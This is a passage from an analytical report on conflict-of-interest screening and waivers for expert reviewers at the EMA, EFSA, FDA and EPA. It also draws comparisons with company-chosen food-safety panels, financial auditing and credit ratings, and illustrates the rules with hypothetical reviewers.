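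The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets no minimum value for shareholdings, so the cardiologist's $12,000 of shares would keep her out of all EMA work, including reviews of other companies' drugs. If she sold the shares, EMA would then consider her other interests.

The old speaking fee would now be the main problem. EMA counts a lecture that a company organises, paid or unpaid, as advice to that company. Because she spoke about heart disease in general, she could not help review any of the sponsor's products for another 18 months. A talk about one named drug would have barred her from reviewing only that drug, unless she wanted to be a rapporteur or a chair.

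Her husband's work for the rival would bar her from reviewing the rival's products but not the sponsor's. This is odd, because the rival would benefit if she reviewed the sponsor's drug harshly. EMA could still act under its general definition, which covers any interest that people might reasonably perceive as affecting her impartiality, but the table of restrictions would not require it to.

The university's grant would not count, because it does not support her own work. If it did support her work, she could still be an ordinary member but could not lead an assessment of the sponsor's products. If she had a personal role in developing a drug under an agreement between the university and the company, that would be a direct interest and would normally keep her off EMA's committees.

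### The European Food Safety Authority

EFSA's board adopted a new independence policy in June 2024. According to EFSA, the policy needed a further decision by the Executive Director to take effect. The detailed rules are in EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025), and EFSA's *Trusted science* dates their adoption to 27 March 2025. The agency's legal staff coordinate the screening.

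People who work for the food industry or hold financial investments in it face unconditional restrictions. For a wide range of other professional interests, the policy sets a two-year cooling-off period, but only if the interest overlaps with the work the expert would do for EFSA (EFSA factsheet, 2024). Experts must also declare how much their interests contribute to their annual earnings. This helps to show whether a fee is a small or large part of someone's income, which the amount alone does not show.

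EFSA sets a separate limit for research funding. Private funding that relates to its activities and benefits an expert should not exceed 25% of her research budget. EFSA therefore accepts that many good scientists take some industry money, and tries to exclude those who depend on it.

Suppose the candidate is a toxicologist, the product is a food additive, and her four interests are in food companies. Under these rules, her shares would disqualify her. She gave her talk 18 months ago, which is within the two-year period, so it would count for another six months if its subject overlapped with her EFSA work.

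The grant would not count towards the 25% limit if it went to another department and did nothing for her research. If all $300,000 supported her laboratory in one year, it would exceed the limit on a research budget of $1 million, where it would be 30% of the total, but not on a budget of $2 million, where it would be 15%. A limit of this kind lets scientists with large laboratories take more money from a company.

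None of these limits settles the question of her husband's pay, which EFSA's legal staff would have to assess under the detailed rules.

### The National Academies

Under the National Academies' broad definition, the cardiologist's shares are plainly a conflict. Her husband's work is probably one too. The definition also covers unfair competitive advantage, which his client could gain if she read the sponsor's confidential data. The university's grant is a much weaker case because she gets nothing from it and has no say over it. The old fee is also a weak case, unless she hopes for more invitations. The definition sets no thresholds, so two careful officials might disagree about her husband's work.

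### Choices for whoever writes the rules

Rule-makers have to decide how long an interest should count after it ends. Past interests can matter because people keep friendships and habits of mind from an old job, and may hope for more work from the same company. Shares are different because a reviewer who has sold them no longer gains if the company does well. It therefore makes sense that EMA ends restrictions when the shares are sold, although a careful rule would also stop the reviewer from buying them back before the decision. For jobs and consulting, any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A year is easy to wait out, but three years can exclude people whose knowledge of a product is still fresh.

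Rules should also cover future interests, because a reviewer who is about to join the sponsor may have a stronger reason to please it than one who left two years ago. US law counts an employer as an interest if the reviewer is negotiating a job with it. EMA goes further and requires members to report that they intend to take an incompatible job, even before they have a contract. It then excludes them from all its work.

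Intellectual commitments are harder to screen for than money, and a rule that excluded everyone with an opinion would exclude most experts. The agencies deal with this partly by looking at what a person has done. The FDA treats past involvement in a lawsuit over the product as a possible appearance problem, and its draft guidance starts from the principle that a member should not review her own work. EMA restricts scientists whose academic research on a medicine has come before the agency for advice or another regulatory step, even if no company paid for the research. Actions are easier to verify than beliefs, and screening for them leaves scientists free to say in public what they think the evidence shows.

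Including rivals requires someone to decide which companies compete with the sponsor. The FDA's approach depends on staff drawing up a good list, and it does catch real cases. For a January 2025 meeting on an injection for leg pain, GAO found that a member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA treated this as a conflict but granted a waiver. EMA addresses the same problem by restricting some experts from all products for the same medical condition, which requires less judgment about markets. The FDA's approach is better on family interests, because EMA does not apply this restriction to them and so does not cover the cardiologist's husband.

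The interests of a reviewer's employer are the hardest to handle fairly. A large university may have contracts with most of the companies in a field, and if every contract counted against every professor, few academics could serve. Ignoring the employer would also be a mistake, because a dean may worry about losing a sponsor's money even if none of it funds her own research. The FDA's distinction between leaders and ordinary staff is a sensible compromise, but it would work better if leaders had to find out what their institution receives.

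Stricter rules also exclude people an agency may want to hear from. After EMA's policy took effect, EFA (2025), a European federation of allergy and airways patients' groups, warned that patient representatives could lose their place in important discussions because they had advised companies on what patients need. Patient representatives are few, and the most experienced are likely to have worked with industry. EMA can still hear a conflicted expert as a witness, who answers questions but takes no part in the committee's deliberations.

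## Granting exemptions and waivers, and how they weaken the rules

After screening, two interests could still keep the cardiologist off the FDA committee. She owns $12,000 of shares in the sponsor, and her husband earns $8,000 a year from a rival. Neither necessarily excludes her, because US practice has several ways to let an expert with a stake in the outcome take part, some of which leave no public record.

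| Route | Who decides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small shareholdings or an employer's interests | Nobody, because it applies automatically | Nothing |
| Waiver | The FDA commissioner or a delegate | The company, a dollar range and the FDA's reasons |
| Seat as an industry representative | The FDA, when it fills the seat | That the member represents industry |
| Panel run by a contractor | The contractor, under its agreement with the agency | Depends on the agency's policy |
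| Interest that has ended | Nobody, unless it creates an appearance problem | Usually nothing |

### Exemptions for small holdings

The criminal statute on financial conflicts lets the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an employee's work. When the National Academies studied the FDA's committees in the early 1990s, the office had not written any exemptions. The FDA therefore had to consider waivers at almost every meeting, which gave the impression that the whole system was compromised. The office issued exemptions in December 1996, in a regulation, 5 CFR Part 2640.

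For a decision about a particular company, such as a drug approval, a committee member may hold up to $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies affected. Her spouse's and minor children's holdings count towards the total. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) tripled this limit from $5,000. The total can reach $25,000 if the excess is in companies that are not parties to the decision, such as the sponsor's rivals. For a decision about a whole class of companies, she may hold $25,000 in any one of them and $50,000 across all of them. Diversified mutual funds do not count, and she may have up to $50,000 in funds that specialise in the affected industry.

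The cardiologist is under the $15,000 limit, so her shares will not stop her from voting on the drug if they are publicly traded and her family owns no more than $3,000 of stock in the affected companies. Nobody outside the FDA will learn about the shares. A price rise of more than 25% would take her over the limit and end her exemption. She would then have to sell some shares, get a waiver or step aside.

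A fixed dollar limit on shareholdings is easy to apply and treats everyone alike, but it ignores how much the committee's advice could move the share price. A member's $12,000 stake in a small company with one drug might triple in value or become almost worthless after the decision, while the same stake in a large manufacturer would barely change.

### Exemptions for employers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) uses an invented company, Alpha Medical, to show when a university's contract disqualifies its staff from advising the FDA. Alpha pays the university to help develop a kidney dialysis device. A researcher there may advise the FDA on Alpha's device for irregular heartbeats, because the advice will not affect the dialysis contract, but he may not advise on the dialysis device, because the contract requires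 the university to do more testing if the advisory committee raises problems.

An exemption from this rule lets advisory committee members take part in matters that affect a whole class of companies or institutions. The researcher could help the FDA with labelling rules for all dialysis devices, as long as the rules would not affect his university differently from others in the same position. The exemption does not cover shares that he owns himself or a single company's application. FDA committee members also have an exemption for products that they prescribe, or that their hospital buys for its patients but has no other connection to.

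The cardiologist does not need an employer exemption, because the sponsor's $300,000 grant to her university pays for research on a different drug. If the grant paid for trials of the blood-pressure drug, she would probably need a waiver even though she received none of the money.

### How a waiver works

If no exemption applies, the agency can grant a named member a waiver for a particular matter. The National Academies explained that a waiver acknowledges the member's conflict of interest and removes the criminal liability she would otherwise face for taking part.

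The statute has two tests for granting a waiver, and the FDA uses the one in 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1) for regular government employees. The agency must find that the employee's interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect their work. Officials can consider the size of the interest relative to the employee's other assets and how likely the decision is to change its value.

Congress added 208(b)(3) in 1989 for members of advisory committees. To grant a waiver under it, the agency must find that its need for the member outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. This test is looser than the one in (b)(1) because it sets no upper limit on the size of the interest. An expert who fails the (b)(1) test can still pass this one if the agency's need is great enough, and the agency that wants her on the committee judges that need.

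*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) analysed 46 waivers from meetings in 2005 and 2006. The FDA commissioned the study from Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm that also runs review panels for the EPA. The FDA had granted 85% of the waivers under (b)(3). FDA staff considered whether the money came from the sponsor or a competitor, whether it went to the member or her employer, and whether the meeting concerned one product or a class of them. They also asked whether the FDA could find the expertise elsewhere, and whether so many scientists had studied the product that any replacement would probably have a similar conflict. Another consideration was whether to grant a limited waiver, which lets a member join the discussion but not vote.

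### Experts who need no waiver

Industry representatives need no waiver because they have no vote. A waiver count therefore leaves out some of the attendees with the clearest interest in the outcome, even though they can influence the discussion. Industry representatives accounted for nine of the 260 attendances that Ackerley and colleagues counted at 16 meetings.

The criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not cover reviewers on contractor-run panels because, unlike outside experts on an FDA committee, they are not temporary government employees. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), a federal appeals court also held that a panel assembled by a contractor to review an EPA document on benzene was not a federal advisory committee, because the agency did not manage or control it. The legal requirements for open meetings and balanced membership therefore did not apply. Such a panel can still follow strict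 conflict-of-interest rules, but those rules come from the agency's policy and its contract, and a reviewer who breaks them does not commit the crime that a committee member would.

The statute also does not cover interests that have ended, so the cardiologist needs no waiver for her $5,000 talk. A reviewer who gave up a $100,000 consultancy the week before a meeting would have no financial conflict either. If the client was the sponsor, she would have an appearance problem, but the FDA could authorise her to take part without a waiver.

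European agencies build more of their exceptions into the screening rules, such as EFSA's 25% allowance for private research funding and the European Medicines Agency's use of excluded experts as witnesses. Neither exception requires an official to decide that a particular scientist is indispensable. The witness role is safer because the committee gets the expert's knowledge without giving her a say in the conclusion. EFSA's allowance lets a scientist participate fully while companies fund some of her research.

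### How Congress tightened and then loosened the FDA's rules

Before 2007, a 1997 law set an additional test for some members of FDA panels on new drugs. They could get a waiver only if the panel needed it for "essential expertise", and the FDA could not grant one if the member's own scientific work was under review. This test is harder to meet than (b)(3). If a panel already has four good cardiologists, a fifth may be useful enough to outweigh a small conflict, but her expertise is unlikely to be essential.

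Waivers were common at the time. GAO reviewed 83 meetings held in 2004 and 2006 and found that 200 of the 1,218 participants, about 16%, had at least one formal permission to take part despite a conflict or the appearance of one. More than half of the meetings included at least one of them. The rate was higher in Ackerley's sample, where 23% of attendances had waivers, partly because the sample included only meetings where the FDA had waived at least one standing member's conflict.

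Congress changed the rules in September 2007 after bad publicity about how the FDA handled conflicts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*. The new law extended the essential-expertise test to all FDA committees and capped the rate of waivers. The cap fell each year from 2008, and by 2012 it allowed three-quarters of the 2007 rate. If the rate had started at 16%, the FDA could still have granted waivers to 12% of members in 2012. Such a cap makes officials save waivers for the cases they care about most, but it does not ensure that any single waiver is justified.

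The FDA added its own limit in guidance issued in August 2008. A member whose disqualifying interests, combined with those of her spouse and minor children, exceeded $50,000 would generally not take part, however much the FDA needed her expertise. The limit did not apply to an employer's interests, so a professor whose university stood to lose a $300,000 contract could get a waiver, while one who owned $60,000 of the sponsor's shares generally could not. The guidance also did not cover past interests.

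The limit would have stopped few of the earlier waivers. In Ackerley's sample, only 17% of the conflicts were worth more than $50,000, and some of those may have involved an employer's money. The FDA's March 2007 draft was stricter. According to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007), it would have excluded anyone with over $50,000 a year in industry ties and denied a vote to anyone with smaller conflicts. The final guidance let the agency decide whether a member with a waiver could vote.

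In 2012 Congress repealed both the cap and the essential-expertise test, which left the FDA with the general federal standard. The $50,000 limit ended in 2019, when the agency withdrew its guidance. The FDA still grants waivers, including the one in January 2025 for the member with stock in two competing firms. The duty to publish is the main part of the 2007 reforms still in force.

### What the FDA publishes about a waiver

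At least 15 days before a meeting, the FDA must post on its website the type, nature and size of each waived interest, along with its reasons for granting the waiver. If the agency learns of the conflict less than 30 days before the meeting, it must post this information as soon as it can, and no later than the day of the meeting.

The FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) contains the disclosure forms. The agency names the company and states whether it is the sponsor or a competitor, though it may leave out the name if it would reveal confidential commercial information. It gives the size of the interest as a range, and the top range for personal and family interests ends at $50,000. The ranges for an employer's interests are much wider, and the top one is "over $300,000". Before taking part, the member must acknowledge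 that the FDA will publish this information.

The FDA began including company names as a matter of policy in 2012, two years after proposing the change. It had asked whether naming companies would discourage experts from serving. The FDA reported that no commenters thought so and that most expected the change to make the process more transparent. This is some evidence that a committee can publish more about its members without losing them, although experts who had already decided against serving may not have commented.

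The forms do not cover exempt interests or the FDA's authorisations for members who may appear to have a conflict. An outsider may therefore see a waiver for a member's shares but not an authorisation for someone who recently worked for the sponsor.

### The FDA's changes in 2025

In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced the removal of industry representatives from expert panels. He argued that their membership damaged public trust, and said that company employees could still attend meetings like anyone else. The policy had limited effect because the representatives could not vote and the drug and device laws provide for an industry seat on the panels. It also did not address waivers for voting members, whose conflicts are harder for the public to see.

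In July 2025, the FDA convened separate expert panels on hormone therapy for menopause and on antidepressants in pregnancy. The law on advisory committees covers groups that give an agency collective advice, so an agency can stay outside it by asking each guest for an individual opinion. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to guests whom the agency has not appointed as government employees. Nobody on such a panel needs a waiver, so the FDA has none to publish.

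Makary defended this approach by saying that formal committee meetings were bureaucratic and expensive, and that their members often had conflicts of interest too. Critics thought the FDA had chosen people who already agreed with it. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the antidepressant panel "alarmingly unbalanced" and complained that only one of its ten experts had spoken about the drugs' importance in pregnancy. In November 2025, the FDA moved to remove prominent warnings from hormone products without first consulting an advisory committee.

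Informal panels can let an agency hear new arguments quickly, but they are a poor remedy for conflicts of interest on formal committees because they drop the screening and disclosure that let outsiders find those conflicts. An agency that picks panelists for their known opinions also loses the benefit of a review that might contradict its position.

### Are experts without conflicts really scarce?

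The main defence of waivers is that companies and regulators want the same experts. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted Scientists*, called this the "shared pool" dilemma, and FDA staff and former committee members described a similar problem to GAO. But GAO also found that the FDA considered word of mouth its most effective recruiting method, even though it produced a limited number of names. Some of the scarcity may therefore come from how the agency recruits.

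Ackerley and colleagues tested the defence in two ways. They began by asking whether members with waivers were more expert than the rest. Their sample contained 124 standing members, of whom 32 had waivers. The researchers scored each member on years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications and h-index, which is the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each. They put each measure on a common scale with this formula, using the lowest and highest values in the sample:

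score = (member's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A member's expertise index was the average of the four scores. For example, one member had 24 years of experience in a sample that ranged from 10 to 48 years, for a score of 14/38, or 0.37. The same member scored 0.50 for 24 years of clinical work, 0.41 for 296 publications and 0.41 for an h-index of 32, which gave an expertise index of 0.42.

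Members with waivers had an average expertise score of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). A typical member would have needed about 260 more publications to close the gap. But expertise had no clear relationship with the size of a member's conflict, so the FDA was not getting better experts by allowing larger financial conflicts.

The conflicts were mostly modest, with half worth $14,500 or less. More waivers covered an interest in a competitor (38) than in the sponsor (12), with six counted in both groups.

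This comparison supports the idea of a shared pool, but it is weaker evidence about whether the FDA needed the waivers. The index measures general achievement, while a waiver is supposed to bring in knowledge of a particular subject. Of the 17 members with waivers whose scores the study lists, five scored below 0.31, the average for members without waivers. The index may underrate some of those five, since nurses and consumer representatives tend to publish less, but their scores do not show that they were irreplaceable.

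The researchers then tried to replace those 17 members with people who had no conflicts. To make the test hard, they chose the four meetings with the most waivers. They searched citation databases and university websites to narrow a list of about 212 experts to 70 candidates, which took about 88 hours, or 75 minutes per candidate. The candidates scored 0.54 on average, well above the members they would replace, although their scores left out clinical experience, which was hard to find online.

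FDA staff searched the candidates' publications for financial disclosures. They found direct ties to pharmaceutical companies for 32 of the 70 and indirect ties, such as company grants, for another five. Thirty had stated that they had no conflicts, and the search found nothing about the other three. In principle, the 30 could have replaced 16 of the 17 members, falling short only in pharmacology, where the FDA needed two people and found one.

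The study nevertheless called the prospect of conflict-free panels "speculative", because the search method missed some conflicts. When FDA staff ran the same search on the 17 members, all of whom were known to need waivers, they found ties for only 13. Three had declared in print that they had no conflicts. Presumably, some of the 30 candidates who appeared to have no conflicts would also turn out to have them.

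This is a fair objection, but the study's figures allow a rough estimate of its size. If the search finds 13 of every 17 people who have ties, or 76%, then the 37 candidates with known ties imply about 48 with ties. That leaves about 22 without any, for 17 places. The estimate depends on a check of only 17 people, and the 22 might not be in the right fields. But the search counted ties to any pharmaceutical company, while the law covers only interests that the meeting would affect, so some of the 48 would have needed no waiver.

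A more serious limitation is that nobody contacted the candidates, so some might have refused or proved unsuitable. The study also predicted much higher recruitment and screening costs and possible delays to decisions, but it gave no estimate in dollars or weeks. The FDA, which had an interest in the answer, paid for the study, carried out the search for conflicts and helped write that part of the report.

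Consumer groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They wrote to the FDA's commissioner that the agency could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). The signatories included the Center for Science in the Public Interest and Consumers Union, according to Drug Store News' *Interest groups dispute study on FDA conflict-of-interest waivers* (2007). The groups were right that the data did not show a general shortage, but nobody had asked the candidates whether they would serve, so "easily" goes too far.

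The scarcity of experts without conflicts probably varies by field. The researchers found ten neurologists who declared no conflicts to fill five places, but only one scholar of health literacy who outscored the member they would replace. An agency that claims such experts are scarce should therefore have to show this for the particular expertise it needs.

### Deciding the cardiologist's waiver

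Only the $8,000 a year her husband receives from the rival could still keep her from voting. The $15,000 exemption covers shareholdings, so it does not apply to this income. If FDA staff conclude that the vote would directly and predictably affect his income, she needs a waiver under 208(b)(3).

Several of the FDA's factors favour her. The money comes from a competitor, and the amount is small compared with the typical conflict in the 2007 study and far below the old $50,000 limit. She also has no personal contract with the competitor. But the meeting concerns a single product that would compete directly with one her husband advises on, and their household would benefit if the product under review failed.

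Whether she gets a waiver should depend on her expertise. If the FDA wants a general cardiologist, it can probably find another, and a waiver would be hard to justify even though the conflict is small. But if the drug may cause a rare disorder of the heart's rhythm, and she is one of a few people who have studied it, the agency has good reason to hear her. It could grant a non-voting waiver, which would let her explain the disorder to the committee. She might still sway other members, but they could allow for her interest because the FDA would have to publish the rival's name and the fee's range, $5,001 to $10,000.

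She could also avoid needing a waiver if her husband ended his contract before the meeting, with no arrangement to resume it, because the financial conflict would then disappear. He might still hope to get the work back afterwards, and a rule that covers only current interests does not address that.

### When a waiver is defensible

An agency should describe the expertise it needs before it considers any candidate. Otherwise officials can write the description to fit the person they already want. The description should be specific enough to test. For example, it could require experience with a named disorder, whereas "leading cardiologist" would describe hundreds of people.

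The agency should then search for someone without a conflict and record whom it approached and why each person was unsuitable. The 2007 study suggests that drawing up a list of names takes hours rather than months. Contacting and screening people takes longer, but a standing list of experts in each field would let the agency do much of that work before it sets an agenda.

Some conflicts should be too large for any waiver. The FDA's $50,000 limit was a reasonable start, but it should have covered an employer's interests when the member runs the department or institution that receives the money. The FDA should also restore the old ban on waivers for people whose own scientific work is under review, because even experts are not good judges of their own studies.

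If the agency still needs a conflicted expert, it should give her the smallest role that meets the need. Often she can just answer questions as a witness. She rarely needs a vote, because the committee can use her knowledge without counting her opinion on approval.

The published reasons for a waiver should be detailed enough for an outsider to challenge the decision. They should identify the missing expertise, describe the search for experts without conflicts and explain why a lesser role would not be enough. Agencies should also publish yearly totals for waivers, appearance authorisations, industry representatives and conflicted guest speakers together. If they report only waivers, they can appear to improve by moving the same experts into roles that don't need one.

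## Choosing and paying the reviewer

A toxicologist with no shares in the sponsor, no consulting contracts and no relatives in the industry would pass every screening test described so far. If the sponsor then picks her and pays her $20,000 for the review, she has a financial tie to the sponsor. Those tests don't cover this tie because they are limited to interests that reviewers have before they are hired. The sponsor would create the same tie by hiring someone else.

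The fee for one review may not matter much if the reviewer receives it whatever she concludes. Future fees matter more, because a reviewer who gets most of her work from a few companies has to wonder how a harsh report would affect later invitations, even if nobody threatens her.

Companies can also shop for a lenient reviewer, which biases the outcome even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose the evidence on a food ingredient is borderline, and 40% of qualified toxicologists would call it safe. A regulator that picked one at random would get a favourable report 40% of the time. A company might instead consult several in private and submit only a favourable report. If each reviewer judges independently and has a probability p of approving, the company's chance of getting at least one approval from n reviewers is:

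1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A company that chooses its own reviewer can commission reviews until it gets a favorable one. If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of writing a favorable report, the chance of getting at least one from three reviewers is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. No declaration form would reveal this selection, because the toxicologist who signs the report believes what she wrote. A company that already knows the reviewers' reputations can choose a favorable one first.

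Whoever hires the reviewer usually sets the questions and owns the report. A sponsor can ask whether an ingredient is safe in breakfast cereal without asking about people who also eat it in bread and yoghurt. If the contract lets the sponsor keep the report private, regulators may never learn of unfavourable findings.

Four common arrangements leave different amounts of this pressure in place:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Main remaining pressure |
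|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run review | The sponsor | The sponsor | Reviewers want more work from the sponsor |
| Contractor-run panel | A firm that the agency hires | The agency | The contractor may miss or tolerate conflicts |
| Publicly ordered review | A regulator, or the sponsor with its approval | The sponsor | Reviewers may sell the sponsor other services |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Many companies, through the fund | Companies can press the fund together |

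### Food ingredients: the company picks and pays

Ingredients "generally recognized as safe" have been exempt from FDA approval since 1958, and the FDA lets a company decide for itself whether an ingredient qualifies. As the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2013) explained in *You think the FDA gets to approve all food additives as safe?*, the company also decides whether to tell the FDA and who sits on any panel that reviews the evidence.

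Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined the 451 decisions that food ingredients were safe that companies voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. They identified who made each decision and applied the Institute of Medicine's criteria for conflicts of interest. An employee of the manufacturer made the decision in 22% of cases, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer did in another 13%. The other 64% were made by expert panels, all picked by either the manufacturer or its consultant.

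Ten experts each served on at least 27 of the 290 panels, and one served on 128. A defender of the system, quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are 'ubiquitous' in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, replied that critics should welcome the involvement of such a frequent panelist, a retired professor who had edited a respected toxicology journal. The professor's expertise may well explain the invitations, but companies would presumably invite an expert less often if he kept finding their ingredients unsafe. The FDA's files can't show how often panels reach that conclusion, because companies have little reason to notify the agency when they do.

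Although the study is strong evidence about who makes these decisions, it is weak evidence about whether the decisions are wrong. Every judgment came from someone the manufacturer employed or had selected, directly or through a consultant, so the researchers had no independent panels for comparison. They also could not count decisions that companies never reported. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), a follow-up ten years later, reported that the conflicts persisted.

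The FDA's 2022 guidance on panels recommends that companies check prospective members for conflicts of interest and choose people with suitable expertise. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves the choice of reviewers to the company, which has the most to gain from a favourable review.

In March 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to decide that ingredients are safe without telling the agency, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The FDA published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026 and is taking comments until 9 December. The rule would require companies to notify the agency of the basis for their conclusions, with seven exceptions. Companies could still sell an ingredient before filing the notice and while the FDA reviewed it, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's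 *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026).

For ingredients already on the market, companies could at first file a short report without the safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). The main duty would apply 18 months after the final rule took effect. Opponents may well challenge the rule in court, since some lawyers doubt that the FDA has the authority to require notices.

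The proposal would make it harder for a company to conceal a decision, and FDA staff could question a weak one. But Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026) confirms that companies would still make the first judgment themselves, so they could go on choosing and paying their own panels.

### What financial audit rules can and cannot fix

People who want to keep company-paid review but make it more trustworthy often borrow rules from financial auditing, where a company also pays the firm that checks its accounts. Many of the US rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron.

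The Act bans an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems. An auditor who had built a client's accounting system would be checking her own work. A firm that earned more from consulting than from the audit might also overlook a problem to protect the larger contract. A similar rule for safety reviews would stop a consultancy from designing a company's toxicity studies and then assessing them.

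Partner rotation addresses an auditor's personal loyalty to a client. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews that work must both hand it over after five years. But the audit firm can keep the client, so the new partner has the same commercial reason to please it. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms as well. Congress did not adopt the idea, but European Union rules generally require listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years, with some extensions.

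Audit firms must also give the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, a written statement at least once a year. In it, the firm describes any relationship that might reasonably affect its independence and confirms that it is independent. Someone therefore has to look for ties and take responsibility for the answer. The requirement does nothing about the audit fee itself, which is treated as normal.

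Sarbanes-Oxley went further by giving the audit committee, rather than the company's managers, the job of hiring the auditor. It also created a separate board to inspect audit firms. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

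### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but from the 1970s the main agencies increasingly charged bond issuers instead. Regulators wrote the ratings into their rules, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Issuers therefore needed a good rating, and they chose and paid the agency that gave it.

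Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into complicated securities and sought the top rating, triple-A, for most of them. A bank could show a deal to several rating agencies and hire the most favourable one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

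The downgrades alone don't prove that fees caused the error, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues come closer to separating the causes. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

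The risk of losing investors' trust over worthless ratings did not prevent this, because the damage to an agency's reputation came years after it had collected the fees, and issuers still needed ratings afterwards.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. This made it more expensive to shop for the best rating, but issuers still chose the agency. In 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities. Congress replaced the proposal with a study, and the SEC never created the assignment system.

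### Contractors who pick reviewers for the EPA

An agency can pay a contractor to recruit the panel so that companies don't choose their own reviewers. The EPA has long done this, and its inspector general has examined the results twice.

*EPA's Selection of Peer Reviewers* (1999), a report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, covers a sample of 32 scientific documents that had undergone outside review or were due for it. Contractors had chosen the reviewers for 12 of them. In three of the 12, EPA staff could not show that the contractor had effectively checked whether candidates were independent. In two of those three, neither the contract nor the contractor's plan specifically mentioned this check. In another four of the 12, the agency picked reviewers without considering that they held EPA grants, although the inspectors found that the grants had little to do with the documents under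 review.

The EPA's own programme offices did no better. For six of the 14 documents for which they chose reviewers, the person in charge did not try to find out about conflicts. The inspectors found no such weakness in the six reviews by the agency's standing advisory committees, which screened members in detail and collected their financial disclosures. The sample was small, but it suggests that having a required procedure matters more than whether an agency employee or a contractor chooses the reviewers.

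Ten years later, contractors were using a conflict questionnaire that the inspector general's earlier work had prompted. The second report, *EPA Can Improve Its Process for Establishing Peer Review Panels* (2009), concentrated on the EPA centre that assesses the health risks of chemicals. The inspectors thought its process was broadly similar to those of four other scientific bodies, but they found several gaps:

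- The centre wanted "impartial" reviewers, but neither its own instructions nor the agency's handbook defined the word.
- Nobody had clearly recorded who made the final decision on a reviewer or how they had resolved a possible conflict.
- The centre had no procedure for a conflict that came to light after the panel had started work.
- One organisation that recruited panels did not search the internet for candidates' ties, although the EPA's contractors did.

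The EPA agreed to fix all of these problems. It promised background searches, signed memos explaining decisions about reviewers, and new written declarations shortly before each meeting.

These promises did not prevent a dispute in 2011 over hexavalent chromium, a metal compound found in drinking water. EPA scientists had concluded in a draft that even small amounts might cause cancer. Five members of a review panel urged the agency to wait for new studies that the chemical industry's trade association was funding, and the EPA postponed its findings.

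According to the Center for Public Integrity's *EPA unaware of industry ties on cancer review panel*, three of the five had worked on the industry side in lawsuits over chromium pollution from a site owned by Pacific Gas & Electric. The company hired one of them as a consultant in the month the panel met and paid him $110,000. Another said his work had ended in the 1990s and he had never known who the client was. The public could not know that some of the people who advised waiting for the studies had ties to a company with a stake in the result, though the advice may have been scientifically sensible.

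The EPA did not fully know what the reviewers had disclosed either. Its contractor, Eastern Research Group, had screened the panel, and agency policy kept the reviewers' disclosure forms private, even from the EPA. Under the handbook, staff were not to change a contractor's conclusions about conflicts, because doing so would compromise the review's independence. An EPA official defended the arrangement by saying that if the agency chose the reviewers itself, it could pick scientists it knew would be friendly. That danger is real, but the EPA's way of avoiding it left the agency unable to check whether companies had influence over the reviewers. The criminal statute that covers federal employees also does not apply to reviewers on such panels, so the contractor's screening was the main safeguard.

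In March 2013 the EPA approved an eleven-step process for contractor-run reviews. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the process lets the agency decide whether a contractor's plan for handling a conflict is acceptable, but that the standards for what counts as a conflict stayed the same. This is a better division of labour because having the contractor propose names makes it harder for the agency to pack the panel, while the agency can still reject a bad choice if it gives its reasons.

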